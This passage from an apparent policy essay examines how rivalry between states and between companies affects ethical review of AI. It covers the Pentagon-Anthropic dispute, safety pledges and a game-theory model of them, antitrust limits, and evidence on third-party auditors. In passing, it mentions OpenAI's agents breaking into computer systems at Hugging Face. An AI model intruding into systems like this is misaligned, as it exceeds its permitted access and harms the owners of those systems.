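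In this case, fear of a rival state strengthened a professional norm, but the norm restrained only publication, not the research itself. As the government took over, secrecy excluded almost everyone who might have questioned the purpose of the research. In June 1945, a group of scientists in Chicago led by James Franck argued in a secret report against using the bomb on Japan without warning. Four senior physicists who had worked on the bomb and advised the government saw no acceptable alternative to using it. About 70 scientists signed Szilard's petition to President Truman in July, but it never reached him. Experts outside the project could not support the dissenters because they did not know the bomb existed.

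Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect a race between states to make AI research more secret, which would hamper public debate about its risks. Some of this secrecy already exists in military work. In a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security customers. The system gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or directly observe how the military uses the model. Anthropic's limits on military use exist only as contract terms.

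The military has good reason not to show its operations to a supplier, so Anthropic's reviewers can test the model before delivery but must trust the customer about everything that happens afterward. An outside evaluator working inside Anthropic would have the same difficulty.

### Google drops its weapons pledge

Google's 2018 principles, which followed the staff protest over Project Maven, listed applications the company would not pursue: weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, technology likely to cause overall harm, and anything that violated international law and human rights. Google removed the whole list on 4 February 2025.

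Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, gave the reason for Google's new AI principles in a company blog post, describing a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and arguing that democracies should lead it. The principles promise human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, and they allow projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Google's reviewers can still object to a weapon under this test, but they can no longer refuse it simply because it is a weapon.

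Google's stated reason was rivalry between states, but commercial rivalry explains the timing equally well. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced defence work in November and December 2024, so Google risked losing a large customer to its usual competitors. A new US president had also taken office two weeks before its decision. Outsiders cannot tell how much each factor contributed.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

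In January 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy to accelerate "America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes the strategy's requirement for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, unless the requirement comes from a statute. The board could therefore waive an ethics check that rests only on the department's own policy.

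By then, the department was in dispute with Anthropic. In autumn 2025, it had told the company to drop all its limits on military use and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defended the two limits on different grounds. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital for national defence but thought current models too unreliable to control them. He considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values even where the law still allows it. More reliable models could therefore remove his main objection to autonomous weapons, but not his objection to surveillance.

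On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might compel it to supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

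Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws on 3 March. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, and the courts reached different conclusions.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
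|---|---|---|
| Law in dispute | A procurement law that covers sabotage by an "adversary" | A 2018 law that covers sabotage or interference by "any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Effect | Blocks the broader designation and related measures | Lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from its own contracts |

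The Pentagon's best argument is that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a combat operation. The appeals court accepted this concern, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would violate its terms. The California court gave the refusals much less weight because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had fixed the problem promptly.

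The government also argues that elected officials should decide how the military uses its tools. MeriTalk quotes acting Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, a Pentagon spokesman denied that the department wanted to do either of the things Anthropic had ruled out. If his denial is accurate, the limits would have restricted the department little in practice, and the dispute was mainly about who could set them.

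The argument from democratic control is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. Anthropic accepted that and offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. The argument is a much weaker reason to stop other agencies and contractors from using Claude for unrelated work. The California court noted that the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic right after barring the company.

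The case was still unresolved in late November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it. The company argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

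Anthropic kept its two limits despite the pressure. The company puts its lost business at billions of dollars, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but it was rich enough to hold a record stock market listing that November. A smaller developer might not have survived. The greater effect may be on other companies, whose reviewers now know what can happen to a supplier that refuses. They may hold back from proposing limits, which outsiders would struggle to detect.

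The dispute is strong evidence that a state can punish a developer for acting on an ethical judgement, but weaker evidence that rivalry between states caused the punishment. The Pentagon wanted an advantage over foreign militaries, and American forces were fighting in Iran by the spring, but a government with no rival might also resent a supplier that sets conditions. In the California court's account, officials wanted to make an example of a critic, a motive that does not depend on foreign rivalry.

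### The argument that restraint helps China

When Amodei, Altman and others called for slower AI development in September 2026, Trump resisted. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, published in the Los Angeles Times, the Associated Press named his opposition and the pressure to beat China among the main obstacles to a slowdown. Altman, by contrast, wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

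The case against restraint depends on three claims: that China would not slow down too, that a slower United States would lose its lead, and that losing the lead would be worse than the risks of hurrying. People who believe the last claim may accept enormous risks. Rendall and colleagues cite a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated defeat as worse than the risk of nuclear war. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this attitude corresponds to an enmity of 1.

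Whether review would cause the United States to lose its lead depends on how long the review takes. If the lead is six to twelve months, in line with Amodei's estimate, a 14-day wait like the one Anthropic is testing would use up about 4% to 8% of it, even if Chinese developers gained a full day for every day of waiting. Six such waits in a year would use up 12 weeks, a serious loss if the lead is only six months. Some reviews also protect the lead, for example by finding security weaknesses that a foreign government could use to steal the model.

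Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the opposite argument in 2024, that the United States should race so that it could later use its lead to work on safety. This is reasonable if the leader does slow down to do that work. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligent AI would share human aims. Nothing in Aschenbrenner's plan forces a government to slow down once it is ahead, and officials can always decide that the lead is still too short.

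### Is the race real?

Talk of a race can also be a way to avoid regulation. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that describing AI as a race was dangerous even if nobody was seriously racing, because the description encourages haste and discourages cooperation. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

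There is substantial evidence that the race between the United States and China to build superintelligence is overstated. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to get there first. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that would benefit from lighter rules. The American government has also allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be strange if it believed that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world.

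Belief in a race can weaken review even if the belief is wrong. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb. In late 1944, American investigators found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near building one. The race had existed mostly in the Allies' minds, but the project no longer depended on it and work continued. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left on grounds of conscience once the German threat had gone.

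A false belief that a rival state is racing to develop AI may also start a race. Rendall and colleagues warn that China could feel compelled to race if it concludes that the United States is doing so.

The remedy still depends on whether officials sincerely fear China. If they do, better information about Chinese AI or an agreement with Beijing could make them more willing to allow time for review. If they are using China as an excuse, neither would help, and they would find another reason to object.

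### China's compulsory ethics committees

China competes for leadership in AI and also requires ethics review. In 2017, its government set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, which embarrassed the government and helped persuade it to tighten research ethics rules.

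In 2023, ten government bodies issued general rules on science and technology ethics review that took effect that December. Universities, research institutes and companies that work in AI, medicine or the life sciences must set up an ethics committee if their research enters sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members, including people from outside the organisation and experts in ethics and law. It can approve a project, demand changes or reject it, and must check approved projects at least once a year.

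Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. The official list includes algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes, and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk. A project can skip the second review if another official approval process already covers its ethics. In August 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft measures specifically for AI. Under the draft, reviewers would consider criteria such as fairness, controllability and transparency, and organisations without their own committee could use a specialised service centre.

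On paper, these committees have more authority than most review bodies at American AI companies. But each organisation appoints the committee that reviews it, and there is little evidence about how committees treat advanced models. Requiring a review also does not guarantee that a genuine one takes place. For example, official investigators found that He Jiankui had forged his ethics approval.

China may be able to compete in AI and still require ethical review because some reviews serve the state's interests as well as the public's. Its list of projects that need a second review includes algorithms that sway public opinion, which worry a government that wants to control political debate. A committee would probably find it harder to stop a surveillance system that the police had ordered. China's rules therefore show that a competing state may protect the kinds of review it finds useful, but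 they don't prove that ethical review in general is safe from national rivalry.

China's rules for AI developers are compulsory, so they are not evidence that voluntary review survives rivalry. They are more relevant to the claim that any legal requirement would give China the lead, since Chinese developers face legal requirements too. But the rules may slow Chinese companies very little if officials enforce them lightly.

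### The US-China dialogue on AI

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely. The Americans used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and promised the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese wrote "in" November.

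The agreement between the US and China set no starting date for the channel and did not settle which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. He added that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. A channel between rival states could therefore lead both to make some voluntary reporting compulsory.

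In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US-China AI dialogue had been established. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". It is unclear whether the planned November round took place.

These steps are modest by the standard Amodei set in September. The Associated Press reports that he ranked possible agreements with China from easiest to hardest: a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as helping people make biological weapons; joint testing of models before release; a speed limit on AI that improves itself; and a general slowdown. The dialogue has not publicly produced even the ban. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks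 the summit's results may be close to as much as current relations allow, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

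## How competition can support review

The US and Chinese governments have agreed on little that would slow developers down, so premise 4, that no other force makes up for the caution that competition removes, matters more. Competition itself could be such a force. A careful company may win customers, staff or investors from its rivals and may pay less for insurance and lawsuits. If these rewards are large enough, having a rival gives a company a reason to review its work more thoroughly.

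The rewards depend on whether outsiders can tell a good review from a bad one. Suppose that buyers would pay $100 for a product whose maker had reviewed it carefully and $60 for one whose maker had not. If they can't tell the two apart and half the products are of each kind, they will pay about $80 for either. A careful company that spends $85 on each product then loses $5 on every sale, so it has to cut its review or leave the market. (The numbers are invented, but the economist George Akerlof described the problem in 1970, using the example of second-hand cars.)

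### Customers and investors

Customers have the most reason to reward a review when it finds faults that would harm them. In the Los Angeles Times, Nick Reese, a former technology official at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggests judging AI companies as we judge airlines, by whether they are on time and have avoided crashes. But AI failures can be harder for customers to notice. Plane crashes are widely reported and public investigators publish their causes, while a business may never learn that its AI model leaked a document. Airline passengers are also the people most likely to die in a crash, whereas the victims of a cyberattack by an AI model may never have bought the model.

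The best-known sign that customers reward restraint comes from early March 2026, when Axios reported that Claude had risen to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. This shows that a public refusal can attract users, or at least that it did not drive them away, but it is poor evidence that users reward careful review. A chart position compares an app with other apps over a few days. It does not show how many people kept using Claude, paid for it, or downloaded it because of the publicity or their dislike of the government. It also does not measure demand from business customers.

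Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause dangerous development that same week, but the downloads still rose. New users could easily see that the company had stood up to the Pentagon, but few would have compared two versions of a long safety policy. The refusal also put Anthropic at a disadvantage, because within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

The 15.9% rise in Anthropic's share price on the day it announced its training delay is also hard to interpret. Investors may have valued the caution, or they may have concluded that a model worth delaying must be very capable. The shares had traded for less than two weeks, so there was little price history to compare the rise with. Researchers would get better evidence by studying many such announcements from several companies and subtracting the whole market's movement on each day. To measure customers' reactions,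 they could compare how much business a developer gained or lost after an independent evaluator published a good or bad report.

### Insurers and courts

Insurers can reward developers for careful review by charging them less. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) lists insurers among the bodies that can indirectly enforce voluntary standards, along with journals, grant funders and consumer-protection agencies. An insurer could inspect a developer before selling it a policy, and could lose money if the inspection was careless.

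Insurance can support review only if developers expect to pay for the harm they cause and insurers can estimate how much a review reduces that harm. Motor insurers learn from millions of accidents which drivers are risky. Insurers of AI developers may learn in the same way about common failures, such as a chatbot that gives customers wrong prices, but they have no comparable record of catastrophes.

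The size of a catastrophe also limits what courts can do. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion. A $1 billion review that removed the risk would greatly benefit the public, but the company would spend more on it than it could expect to save.

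Liability can discourage a company from writing down what its reviewers find, since a lawyer can show a court any warning that managers ignored. Courts can counter this by treating the failure to hold a proper review as negligence in itself.

Amodei wants new AI laws to leave existing liability intact, so that a company that obeyed every safety rule could still be liable if it failed to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and calls liability vital but not sufficient. Voluntary statements of responsibility are much weaker. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) describes principles that the British king launched on 4 December with executives from several leading developers. Under these principles, developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms",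 but someone harmed by a model could not use them to sue.

### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Anthropic's founders believed that a careful company could improve the whole industry by competing in it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, the public can supervise AI better after reading detailed risk analyses, and good practices attract talented staff, which encourages rivals to match those practices.

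Amodei gives the most detail about recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because developers compete hard for researchers. But it works only if candidates know which practices are real, and they usually see a company's published policy and reputation, not its launch meetings. Mowshowitz also worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much it matters to recruits. Amodei names no practice that spread this way, so outsiders cannot check his account.

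The spread of written safety policies seems to support him. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and twelve other organisations had followed by October 2025. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, Amodei pointed out in 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs voluntarily.

Governments had been asking for such policies, however. In autumn 2023, Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and several did so that month. OpenAI could have been copying Anthropic or responding to the same requests when it published its framework in December 2023, while the burst of publications before the Paris summit looks more like a response to the deadline.

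A researcher could separate the two explanations by checking whether features that no government had requested appeared first at one company and then at its closest competitors for staff. If companies were copying one another, those competitors should adopt the features sooner than developers who recruit elsewhere. Adoption should instead cluster around official deadlines and fade when a new administration loses interest if companies were responding to governments.

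Embedded evaluators are the best recent example of one firm copying another. Altman matched Amodei's promise almost at once, although OpenAI was also under pressure after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later granted narrower access than Anthropic did. A rival has the strongest reason to copy what outsiders notice, which in this case was the announcement.

Weaker policies spread too. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception it makes when competitors are careless, and within about six months five other developers had published clauses about marginal risk. The evidence that these companies copied Anthropic is no better than the evidence that good practices spread. But if a respected company's example can raise standards, it can probably also lower them, since rivals can point out that even the careful company has loosened its rules.

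Amodei also acknowledges that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He thinks the strategy still works for a company that is not ahead, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, which is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate. Which of them is right depends partly on how much Anthropic has sped up the field, which neither measures.

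### A model of pledges with penalties

A company that copies a rival's good practice can drop it without penalty. Han and colleagues modelled pledges that carry a penalty if broken. In their model, two firms race through a series of development steps to win a large prize. A firm that plays Safe moves 1 step per round and pays a small cost. A firm that plays Unsafe avoids that cost and moves s steps (s > 1), but has a probability r of losing everything it has earned.

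This example uses s = 1.5 and r = 60%, and ignores the small sums that firms earn or spend along the way. If both firms play Safe, they split a prize worth 100 per round and earn 50 each. If both play Unsafe, they finish 1.5 times as fast but keep their earnings only 40% of the time, so each expects 50 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 30. If only one plays Unsafe, it wins the whole prize and expects 100 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 60, while the safe firm gets nothing. Each firm does better by playing Unsafe whatever the other does, although both would prefer 50 to 30. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios applied to the real companies in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

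Han and colleagues find such a conflict when r is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), or 33% to 78% in this example. Below that range, both firms gain if both take risks. Above it, firms that copy their more successful competitors end up playing Safe without any rule, at least when only two firms race. This safe region disappeared in earlier work with more competitors.

The new model lets firms pledge to play Safe before the race begins. The pledge applies only if both make it. A firm can then follow one of five strategies:

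| Strategy | Pledges? | If both firms pledge | If they do not | Punishes a partner who breaks the pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing pledger | Yes | Safe | Unsafe | Yes |
| Lenient pledger | Yes | Safe | Unsafe | No |
| Cheat | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe | No |
| Safe outsider | No | Does not arise | Safe | No |
| Open risk-taker | No | Does not arise | Unsafe | No |

Punishment slows the cheating firm and usually the firm that punishes it. In one example, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the cheat loses its advantage. If punishing instead reduces the honest firm's speed from 1 to zero, some cheats survive. Pledges therefore work only if the penalty hurts the offender much more than the firm imposing it. The results are similar when an outside institution punishes instead.

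Punishing pledgers, who play Unsafe against a firm that has refused to pledge, prevail in the lower part of the conflict range. With r = 60%, two punishing pledgers earn 50 each, while an open risk-taker facing one earns only 30, so refusing to pledge brings no advantage. Safe outsiders prevail at higher risks, and open risk-takers prevail at risks below the range.

Han and colleagues prefer the pledge system to punishing all risk-taking because a regulator may not know how large the risk is. If r were only 10%, two unsafe firms would each expect 50 × 1.5 × 0.9 = 67.5, more than the 50 they would each earn by playing Safe. A penalty on all risk-taking could stop them from taking a risk that benefits both, but under the pledge system they can decline to pledge.

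That argument is weaker for the harms that ethical review is meant to prevent. In the model, the collective benefit is what the firms earn, and a disaster harms only the firm that took the risk. If an unsafe product could also injure thousands of strangers, a 10% risk might be far too high even when both firms profit from it, and letting the firms decline to pledge would leave those strangers unprotected.

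The pledges in this model are also much more binding than most AI commitments, because firms can see when a partner has cheated and can slow it down. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it faced criticism but no set penalty, and its rivals had no power to delay its next model. Han and colleagues regard sanctions as essential, so their results support adding penalties to voluntary commitments more than they support existing ones. The model also gives little reason to make promises conditional on having a partner, because safety was similar in a version where pledgers played Safe even without one.

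### Proposals for rivals to slow down together

In September 2026, Amodei proposed an agreement among rival companies as the second step of his plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Leading developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Evaluators embedded in each company would check that it kept to the agreement, much as some banking regulators place supervisors inside banks.

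He thought regulation would work best because it also covers companies that refuse to cooperate. Since laws take time, he said companies should set standards together in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wanted an antitrust waiver, which would exempt competing developers from competition law so they could discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026).

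Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed different versions of the plan within hours. Altman said that OpenAI could act on safety without waiting for a law or an exemption. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) reports that Musk wanted American developers and three or four leading Chinese ones to test each other's models before release. In *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, Hoffman (2026) thought a cartel would probably not form, because technology executives are too competitive and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not want to join one. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Associated Press that the necessary cooperation between companies and governments was "highly unrealistic".

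Companies have found it easier to agree on general promises. In November, ten developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, signed a declaration agreeing to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta did not sign and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

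In December, the six signatories of the White House Accord accepted dates for some of its measures. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company hired an auditor on time, but they won't be able to judge the quality of the audit unless someone publishes it.

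### The planned standards body

Talks about a permanent standards body began before Amodei's essay. In July 2026, Hassabis proposed an American-led organisation similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

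Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they intended to go ahead without it and hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of that report, adds that a White House plan for a joint public-private body had stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

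SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether it would test models itself or how it would divide the work with the government's testing centre. The companies do not appear to have launched SAFA by early December.

An accredited auditor could help customers, insurers and recruits, whose main problem is that they can't judge a review for themselves. But SAFA would lack FINRA's legal backing. American law requires most stockbrokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a government agency oversees FINRA. A developer that SAFA expelled could go on selling its models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing cannot change companies' behaviour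 without other measures, including a duty to fix the faults that testers find. Han and colleagues contrast vaccine developers, who must show the authorities evidence of safety before they can collect their reward, with the winner of an AI race, who can usually just release its product.

### Competition law as an obstacle

American competition law allows a company to slow its AI development alone but makes it risky for rivals to agree to do so. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering their benefits. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could regard a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, and that existing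 exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

The argument that competition endangers the public has failed in court. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous work. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected that defence because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition benefits the public, and only Congress can make exceptions. AI companies that agreed to slow down on the grounds that racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

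Coordination between AI companies carries a real legal risk. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) explains that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver. The suit may well fail, since executives can hold the same opinion without having agreed to anything, but it gives the companies' lawyers a reason to discourage even public discussion.

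An article in Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause is potentially the most valuable form of cooperation on safety, but also the most likely to raise antitrust concerns. Antitrust law is a smaller obstacle to other kinds of cooperation, such as sharing a test or warning a rival about a security flaw, because they do not restrict any company's output. Miller thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. Some of their caution may therefore come from uncertainty, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also describes as a concern inside the companies.

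Officials could reduce that uncertainty without allowing a slowdown. An earlier Lawfare article, from March 2026, proposed that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission state that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would create a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats. Neither proposal would clearly protect an agreement to limit the pace of development.

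### Do common rules protect the leading companies?

Critics suspect that the leading companies want common rules to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic's plan follows a familiar pattern: a company accepts a burden, then asks the state to impose it on rivals less able to bear it.

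Fixed costs favour large companies. An evaluation programme that costs $50 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, but half at a company with $100 million. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. No proposed rule requires that much spending, but few new developers could afford it if customers or regulators came to expect it.

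Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objects mainly to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules under the protection of an antitrust waiver. The Los Angeles Times quotes this from his written reply to Amodei's essay. Gomez has a commercial interest too, but he does not appear to oppose all common standards, since Cohere signed the November declaration. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers and regulators.

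The content of the rules is a better guide to their quality than the companies' motives. A developer that sincerely feared a race would ask for rules that bound its rivals, and so would one that wanted to weaken those rivals. Rules that apply only to the most capable models would spare most small developers, but a requirement that every developer hire an accredited auditor would burden them. SAFA's first evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of openly available models, so the initial burden would fall on the three founders. But the founders would help decide which models count as "frontier", and a later change to that definition could subject a competitor to standards it had no part in writing.

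## Which features help a review body withstand pressure

Premise 3 holds for most developers because the managers who set up an ethics panel can also shorten, narrow or overrule its reviews. The premise would be false for a developer that had given up this power, for example by letting someone else choose its reviewers or by signing a contract that allows the reviewers to hold back a release.

Few AI developers have tried any of these arrangements, so nobody has measured which works best for AI. There is better evidence from other fields. Governments and investors have long relied on private inspectors of factories, cars, bonds and medical research, and researchers have measured how honest some of those inspectors are. Most of these inspections are compulsory, so they cannot show whether a voluntary review would survive. But an inspector who depends on a company for work has a reason to please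 it whether or not the law requires the inspection.

### Who appoints and pays the reviewer

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

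The written rules were strict. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could close a polluting plant or cut off its electricity. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

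Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They studied 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half of them for two years of audits under new rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
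- Staff from engineering colleges came back unannounced to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

A 20% chance of a re-check is a bigger threat than it sounds. If the checks fell on readings independently, an auditor who invented ten readings would have a probability of only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of escaping all of them. (The real chance of escape was probably higher, because one visit covered several pollutants.)

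The other plants kept the old system, and near the end of the second year the researchers re-measured pollution at a sample of those too. The old audits were very unreliable. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but the re-checks found 59% above it. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, but only 19% of the re-check readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

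The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Duflo and colleagues found that when an audit firm worked under both systems at once, it reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of particle readings under the new system still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

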